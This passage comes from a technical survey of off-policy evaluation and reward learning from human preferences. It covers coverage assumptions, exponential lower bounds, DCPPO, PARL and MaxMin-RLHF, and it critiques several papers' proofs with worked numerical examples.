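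The argument assumes that some states are worth at least three quarters of the maximum remaining reward and others at most a quarter, and that the process can reach both kinds from any state. In *Variance-Aware Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the H² factor is tight only for such processes, where the next state's value varies a lot. Their version estimates this variance and gives less weight to noisy records, so its error bound is smaller when values vary little.

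### Why the errors add up

Each regression uses the output of the one before, but errors don't multiply from step to step. An error in the next state's value enters the current step through an average over next states, and averaging cannot enlarge it. Duan and Wang make this precise by measuring the size of functions under a distribution that the target policy leaves unchanged. Averaging over the true transitions never increases a function's size under this measure.

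The estimated transitions can increase it by a factor of up to 1 + δ per step, where δ is of order √(dH/N). Over 100 steps, a factor of 1.01 compounds to 2.7 and a factor of 1.1 to almost 14,000. The method therefore needs δ to be at most about 1/H, which requires N to be of order dH³ or more. With that much data, the errors from the H steps add up rather than compound.

### Completeness and realizability

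The result also assumes completeness, which means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Linear transitions and a linear reward guarantee this, as in the previous section. Realizability is a much weaker assumption, requiring only that the class contain the target policy's true Q-function.

Realizability does not guarantee that a policy's value can be estimated from a reasonable amount of data. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Ruosong Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) constructed a problem with H steps in which the Q-functions of all policies are linear in d features and the data cover every feature direction equally well. Any method still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With 20 features and 10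 steps, that is 10 billion samples.

Each step of their example has d/2 ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which does not. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary ones divided by √(d/2), so a linear function that equals v at every ordinary state equals √(d/2) · v at the special one. One action leads from each ordinary state to the next step's special state. With 20 features, an average reward of 0.00001 at the last step's ordinary states grows by a factor of √10 per step, to a value of 1 at the start. The rewards recorded at those last states are +1 or −1 almost equally often, and distinguishing an average of 0.00001 from zero takes about 10 billion of them.

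Completeness fails in this example. Hidden rewards at the special states make the true Q-function exactly linear, but if the estimate is slightly wrong, these rewards no longer balance and the next function falls outside the class. The restricted divergence does not indicate this problem, since 1 + χ² is only 20 at each step. Ruosong Wang and colleagues show that evaluation is feasible under completeness, or if the data distribution is close enough to the target policy's.

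More recent work replaces this choice between assumptions with a single measure of coverage. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) assume only realizability and study discounted values. Their estimator, LSTDQ, solves for the weights of the Q-function in one step. Apart from regularization, it is the estimator Duan and Wang had already proposed for the discounted case. Amortila and colleagues measure how well the data cover the features predicted by the best linear model of how features evolve, whereas Duan and Wang's measure uses the features that the target policy would actually encounter.

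In the hard example, the special state's features stay the same from step to step under the target policy, but the best linear model fitted to the data multiplies them by √10 each time, or 100,000-fold over ten steps. Under completeness, the linear model is exact, so the two sets of features coincide and the new measure reduces to the standard one, making the 2020 analysis a special case. The new bound doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, because realizability alone does not keep the new measure small. The new bound's sharpest form holds only once the sample is large enough, and the required size can depend on how close the estimator's equations are to having no unique solution.

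### Deep networks

Linear features are a poor fit for images or text. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*, with Mengdi Wang among the authors, replaced the linear regressions with convolutional neural networks. They assume that the inputs, though recorded as D numbers, lie on a smooth surface of much lower dimension d. In one simulated walking task, for instance, a 200 × 300 image shows a state that the simulator stores as 24 numbers. With K records per step, the error is of order

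κ · H² · K^(−α/(2α + d))

where κ is the average over steps of √(1 + χ²) and α measures the smoothness of the functions to be learned. If d = 24 and α = 12, the exponent is −1/4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. If the 60,000 pixels took the place of d, halving it would take more data by a factor with about 1,500 digits.

The restricted divergence matters more here than in small tables. Earlier work on neural networks measured coverage by the largest ratio of the target policy's probabilities to those of the data. For two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by one standard deviation, this ratio is unbounded in the tails. The ordinary chi-squared divergence between the same two curves is e − 1, about 1.7, and the restricted one is no larger.

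### Replacing rewards with human choices

All these methods need recorded rewards. Li, Ji and colleagues, again including Mengdi Wang, removed this requirement in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Their method uses two datasets for each step. One contains K transitions without rewards, gathered by an unknown behaviour policy. The other contains K_HF human choices, each among two state-action pairs and a fixed third option whose reward is zero by definition. The choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, extended to three options.

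The third option is included because comparisons alone don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that this is harmless when the goal is to learn a policy. In evaluation, however, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the estimated value by H. The fixed option sets the zero point, but ordinary comparisons of two answers have no such reference.

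Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm

1. fits a neural network to the choices by maximum likelihood, and subtracts the network's value for the fixed option so that this option scores zero;
2. uses the result as the reward in fitted Q-evaluation, with a second network for the Q-function.

The analysis assumes a version of completeness and inputs of intrinsic dimension d. It also assumes that the reward has the form f(ψ(s,a)), where ψ compresses the state and action to d̃ numbers and both functions have smoothness α̃. Leaving out logarithms and a smaller term, the error is then at most of order

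H · κ₁ · K^(−α/(2α + d)) + H · (κ₁ + κ₂) · (reward error)

Here κ₁ is the sum over steps of √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence between the target policy's visits and the transition data, and κ₂ is the same sum for the preference data. Both reuse the divergence exactly as Duan and Wang's 2020 paper defines it.

The mismatches add because they apply to separate errors at each step. The regression error is measured on the transition data, and the first mismatch converts it to the target policy's distribution. The reward model's error is measured on the preference data, and the second mismatch converts it in the same way. Error also carries over from the following step, but averaging over next states does not enlarge it. If 1 + χ² is 100 for both datasets, each mismatch contributes a factor of √100 = 10, so the combined factor per step is 10 + 10 = 20, compared with 100 if the factors were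 multiplied.

The proof has a gap here because it bounds the reward model's error on the transition data with a theorem that covers only the preference data. If the preference data cover the transition data badly, a third mismatch should appear in the bound and multiply the first. The gap looks repairable, since the fitted reward is itself a network and a large enough Q-network could reproduce it exactly.

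### How many labels are enough

Few labels suffice when the reward error shrinks quickly with K_HF, so that the transition data remain the bottleneck. How quickly it shrinks depends on an exponent that the paper gives inconsistently. The main theorem prints

reward error ≈ K_HF^(−α̃/(2α̃ + 2d))

with the dimension d of the full state-action space. The surrounding text has the reward's own dimension d̃ in that place, and so does the paper's earlier theorem on reward learning. The last line of the proof has a third version. The difference is large. In the following examples, d = 16, α = 2 and there are a million transitions per step, so the first term of the bound shrinks as K^(−1/10):

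| Smoothness of the reward | Dimension in the exponent | Labels per step to match the transition error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | d̃ = 2 | about 250 |
| 2 | d = 16 | about 63 billion |
| 16 | d = 16 | about 250 |

The assumptions support the printed d, although it looks like a misprint. The proof has to approximate ψ with a network, and ψ takes inputs from the d-dimensional space, yet the proof counts only what a d̃-dimensional function would require. This cannot be right in general, because any smooth reward fits the assumed form with d̃ = 1 if ψ is the reward itself and f returns its input unchanged. If d̃ set the rate, every smooth function of 16 variables would be about as easy to learn as a function of one variable, which contradicts well-known lower bounds for regression. A small d̃ helps only if ψ is known in advance or is much easier to learn than a general function of the inputs, as it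 might be when a pretrained model supplies the features. Otherwise, any improvement in the rate has to come from smoothness, as in the last row of the table.

Li and colleagues write that their theorem explains why RLHF succeeds with small preference datasets and relatively small reward models. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, but they offer little evidence that real rewards meet it. Because small datasets and networks were enough in earlier studies, they infer that human preferences have a low-dimensional structure, which they then use to explain why small datasets are enough. The comparison between K_HF and K is also of little use for understanding single-turn RLHF, which has no transitions to learn.

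Another possible explanation is that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which is the standard used in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). The number of labels needed then depends on the gaps between rewards and on how well the comparisons connect the responses, a result the paper credits to Pukdee and colleagues. A moderately wrong reward can still rank most pairs correctly, even though it would give a wrong estimate of a policy's value.

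Differences between reward models may also have little effect on policy training. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models produced by several methods. Some predicted preferences markedly better than others, but the policies trained with them on fixed datasets performed similarly when averaged over 12 tasks from the D4RL benchmark.

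## Learning rewards from human choices (2023–2026)

The evaluation method at the end of the previous section needed people to choose among options placed side by side. Often nobody has asked people for such choices, but there is a record of what someone did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang (2023) learn a reward and then a policy from such a record. (This Yang is Zhuoran Yang of Yale, not Lin Yang.) Their data are n episodes of H steps by one person, with states and actions but no rewards. Despite the title, the problem is closer to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, than to the RLHF pipeline for language models.

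### Rewards from one person's actions

The model of behaviour is dynamic discrete choice, which comes from economics. John Rust used it in 1987 to study when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines, a problem much like the run-or-repair machine. The person looks ahead but is not fully consistent. At each step the person adds a random noise term to the Q-value of every action and takes the action with the highest total. With the standard choice of noise, this gives

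P(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a)) / (sum over all actions a′ of e^(Q(s,a′)))

For two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q-values in place of rewards. The Q-values discount future rewards by a factor γ that describes the person's own foresight, and at γ = 0 the person considers only the immediate reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that machine learning researchers have studied the same model under the name entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning.

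Li, Yang and Wang's method, DCPPO, first finds the Q-values that make the recorded actions most probable. If the person repairs a worn machine 73% of the time, the Q-value of repairing it must be 1 higher than that of running it. Only differences between Q-values can be inferred from choices, so the method sets their absolute level by assuming that one reference action has a Q-value of zero in every state.

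The next step recovers the reward. Fitted Q-evaluation knows the rewards and uses the Bellman equation to find the Q-values. DCPPO has the Q-values and solves the same equation for the reward, by regressing

estimated Q(s,a) − γ · estimated V(next state)

on the features of the state and action. If an action has a Q-value of 3 and leads to states worth 2 on average, its reward is 1 when γ = 1 and 2 when γ = ½. The analyst therefore has to know how far ahead the person looks.

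Li and colleagues write that the reference action does not affect their further analysis, but it restricts the problem. Their rewards are never negative, so when γ is above zero, an action can be worth zero only if it earns nothing and leads to states where nothing can be earned, as quitting does. If no such action exists, the recovered reward is off by a different amount in each state. When γ = 1, these shifts cancel over an episode except for a constant, and the best policy stays the same. DCPPO later plans without discounting, so when γ is below 1 the shifts do not cancel, and the recovered reward penalizes states in which the reference action is valuable.

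van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, work out exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour. They use a close variant of the model, in which the person also counts the value of future noise terms. In that variant the logarithm of the choice probability can itself stand in for the reward. It gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the analyst discounts the future as the person does.

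### Planning with pessimism

In its last step, DCPPO uses the recovered reward to plan a policy. Suppose a well-tried action is worth 0.6, while a rarely tried one is worth 0.2 but is wrongly estimated at 0.9. A planner that used only the estimates would choose the second. The optimistic agent in value-targeted regression could correct this error by trying the action and learning from the result, but DCPPO gets no new data. It therefore subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are fewer data. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, the penalty is proportional to 1/√(count + 1), so a pair with 99 records gets ten times the penalty of a pair with 9,999.

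The penalty prevents an action that the data barely cover from being chosen just because its value was overestimated. The data then need to cover only the states and actions that the best policy would visit, a condition known as single-policy coverage. Li and colleagues state this condition in terms of features. In every direction of feature space, the data must contain at least a fixed fraction c of what the best policy would produce. This implies that 1 + χ², the quantity that governed the error of off-policy evaluation, is at most 1/c for the best policy.

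Under this condition, and leaving out logarithms and the factor for coverage, DCPPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

A · d^(3/2) · H² · e^H / √n

where A is the number of actions and d the number of features. The guarantee rests on linear transitions, for which Li and colleagues cite Yang and Wang's 2019 paper among others. They also cite the 2020 paper on off-policy evaluation, for how errors shrink when the data cover every feature direction. But the pessimistic planning comes from work by Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang, and the proof uses neither the restricted divergence nor value-targeted regression.

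### The exponential factor

When the rewards are observed, the corresponding bound has no factor of A · e^H. At H = 10, e^H is about 22,000. Since the error shrinks as 1/√n, offsetting this factor takes about 22,000², or 5 × 10⁸, times as many episodes.

The factor enters when the method converts choice probabilities into values, and is absent from the bound on the estimated probabilities. Q-values can differ by as much as H, and when the difference is already large, increasing it hardly changes the probabilities. A person who values one action 9 above another picks it 99.988% of the time, and a difference of 10 raises this only to 99.995%. Li and colleagues leave open whether the factor can be improved. They prove no lower bound, and a good policy may not require such precise values, because imitating someone who almost always takes the best action would work well even though that person's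 choices reveal little about how bad the alternatives are.

The same difficulty affects pairwise comparisons of answers, where the range R of the rewards takes the place of H. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, overcame it for an agent that can choose which answers to compare. If new answers are always compared with weak ones from the starting policy, good and excellent answers both win nearly every time, and the results don't distinguish them. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals with the policy it has just learned. Each interval improves on the opponent by at least a constant amount of reward, so about R intervals are enough.

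The number of samples then grows as R⁷. At R = 10 this is 10 million, compared with 5 × 10⁸ for the square of e^R. The main theorem assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SE-POPO's answers beat the starting model's 73.3% of the time, a small gain over two earlier methods (73.0% and 72.4%). *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that likewise avoids exponential growth in R by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards. DCPPO cannot use this approach because it learns from a fixed record, so nobody can ask the person to choose between closer alternatives.

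Pessimism removes a different kind of exponential factor, which arises when a KL penalty of weight τ keeps the policy close to a starting policy. For problems with many steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) first derives a bound with the factor e^(H(H+1)/τ), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ at H = 10 and τ = 1, then removes the factor by using pessimistic estimates. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports a similar improvement for single-step problems, where the analysis by Wu and colleagues depends exponentially on 1/τ. DCPPO is already pessimistic, but its e^H factor remains because it comes from inferring values from choices.

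The newer work on dynamic discrete choice does not remove the factor either. Van der Laan and colleagues obtain errors of order 1/√n with valid confidence intervals, but they assume that the person takes every action in every state with at least some fixed probability. If the values of two actions differ by 10, that probability must be below 1 in 22,000, so the factor is still present through this assumption.

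### When the reward changes its own data

DCPPO learns the reward once, from a fixed record. Many RLHF systems for robots instead work in a loop: they train a policy on the current reward model, show people pairs of the policy's runs, and refit the reward model to their choices. A change in the reward model then changes the policy, which changes the runs on which people will judge the reward model. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, with Mengdi Wang among the authors, write this loop as a bilevel problem. With ν for the parameters of the reward model and θ for those of the policy, it is

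maximize over ν: G(ν) = average of log P_ν(human choice), over pairs of runs from the policy θ*(ν)

where θ*(ν) maximizes the average total reward under the reward model ν

Here P_ν is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice, computed from the total rewards of the two runs. Because ν appears both in the probability and in the policy that generates the runs, the gradient has two terms:

dG/dν = average of [d/dν log P_ν(choice)] + average of [log P_ν(choice) · d/dν log(probability of the runs under θ*(ν))]

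Earlier methods compute only the first term because they treat the collected runs as fixed while fitting the reward. The second term depends on how the trained policy shifts when the reward model changes. Chakraborty and colleagues, who say they build on Ghadimi and Wang's bilevel algorithm, compute this shift with its implicit gradient. With one parameter on each level, the gradient is −V_νθ / V_θθ, where V is the policy's average total reward. Later work on human feedback adopted this tool more directly than any other covered here. The new element is that the inner solution determines which data the outer objective averages over, whereas the data distribution in the 2018 paper was fixed.

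Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, updates the policy several times for each update of the reward model. Over T reward-model updates, the average squared length of the outer gradient shrinks as 1/T. They call this a sample complexity, but they assume access to exact gradients and second derivatives, so the result bounds the number of updates but not the number of human choices each one needs. It also guarantees only a point where the gradient vanishes, which may not be the best reward model.

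The inner problem must have a unique optimum and an invertible Hessian. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest tabular or softmax policies, but an ordinary softmax policy fails this condition. Adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged, so the optimum is not unique and the Hessian has no inverse. Their formula for the Hessian is also incomplete because it ignores how a change in the policy changes the runs being averaged, the same sort of omission that PARL was meant to correct. For a policy that picks between rewards of 1 and 0 with equal probability, the formula gives a second derivative of −1/8, while the true value is 0.

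The objective itself has a further problem, because its second gradient term can favour a wrong reward. Suppose a safe action always earns 3, while a gamble earns 4 or 0 with equal chance. Under the true reward, the policy chooses the safe action, so both runs in every pair are equally good and the human is equally likely to choose either. This gives G = log ½ = −0.69. If the modelled reward of both outcomes of the gamble is raised by 10, the policy gambles instead. Half of the pairs then contain one good and one bad outcome, and the reward model predicts the human choice in those pairs almost perfectly. G rises to −0.39, although the policy's true average reward has fallen from 3 to 2. In an algorithm that holds the runs fixed while fitting the reward, such a change would not raise G.

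Chakraborty and colleagues compared A-PARL with PEBBLE, a leading method for learning from preferences, and with PEBBLE plus SURF, which adds unlabelled data and data augmentation. They tested the methods on a simulated walker and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. A-PARL earned more reward than both baselines and needed up to 63% fewer samples. After 500,000 steps its robot opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck. Simulated teachers, not people, gave the preferences, judging by the true reward with some deliberate mistakes. The results support the algorithm on these tasks, but its theory does not cover neural-network policies, whose optimal parameters are not unique.

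Later theory explains why fresh data help even without the second gradient term. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the on-policy version, each batch compares responses from the current policy. If the first batch is large enough, training on it brings the policy closer to the target. The improved policy then generates more informative responses, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

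If C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target, reaching an error of ε takes about C · log(1/ε) comparisons. Any method that samples only from the starting policy needs at least on the order of C/ε². With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is about 46,000 comparisons against 100 million. The logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors at a fixed batch size, because human choices are random and a batch of m comparisons leaves an error of at least about 1/√m. Kim and colleagues do not differentiate through the policy's training, so their result supports PARL's premise that the source of the data matters, but not its remedy.

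### One reward for several groups

The methods so far assume that a single reward explains the choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), again including Mengdi Wang, study what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose 80% of users prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer B with the same probability. In the pooled data, users choose A 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 74% of the time. A single reward model fitted to these data gives A a reward about 1 higher than B's. The true difference is 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority, so the trained policy moves further from what the minority wants.

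Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the minority's loss, compared with a policy trained for the minority alone. Leaving out some constants, the printed bound is

loss ≥ ε(1 − η) / (τ²D²)

where η is the minority's share of the data, D is the largest size of a feature vector and τ is the weight of the KL penalty. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. The appendix does not support this formula. It first bounds the loss by the squared distance between the reward parameters fitted to the pooled choices and those that fit the minority alone, and an earlier lemma shows that this distance is at least ε(1 − η)/(4D). Squaring the lemma gives ε²(1 − η)² in the numerator, but the last line of the proof squares only the denominator. For ε = 0.2 and η = 0.2, the numerator falls from 0.16 to about 0.026. The proof also takes the curvature of the KL penalty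 to be 1 when it is τ, so τ² should be τ.

The corrected bound still grows as the minority becomes smaller or its preferences more distinct. But it compares the single-reward policy with one made for the minority alone. Any compromise between the groups would serve the minority less well than that policy, so the theorem doesn't support one compromise over another.

As a compromise, Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximizing the reward of the worst-off group. They first sort users into groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices and then refitting the models. In each round of training, they find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and update the policy for that group. The paper has no transitions to learn and does not analyse coverage, so it uses none of the four earlier results.

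One of the main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, with GPT-4 playing users who wanted either friendly, humorous answers or unfriendly ones. With ten friendly users to each unfriendly one, single-reward training beat the base model in 56% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. Max-min training reached 58% and 56%, but with users evenly split between the groups. Single-reward training on an even split reached 56% and 53%. With only 50 test prompts, max-min training's remaining advantage is one or two answers.

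*MPO*, by Wang (a different Wang), Gui and colleagues (2025), raises several practical objections to max-min training. The method needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. Badly estimated rewards can also lead to unintended behaviour. The scale of the rewards matters too, because if one reward model scores every answer lower than the others do, its group always counts as the worst off and the policy ignores everyone else.

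MPO instead trains a separate policy for each preference, raises each policy's probabilities to the power of a weight, multiplies them together and rescales the result. Wang and colleagues tested MPO on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With a strong KL penalty, its lowest win rate against the starting model was 53%, compared with 46% for max-min training. With a weak penalty, the figures were 46% and 45%, so both methods made the model worse on at least one objective. MPO also has to keep all the policies in memory.

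Choosing MPO's weights is a nested-average problem of the kind Wang, Fang and Liu studied in 2014. The objective averages, over prompts, the logarithm of an average over responses, and the logarithm of a sampled average is biased. MPO reduces the bias by drawing a batch of responses for each prompt. The 2014 method was designed to avoid such batches, but a single running average would not work here because the inner average is different for every prompt.
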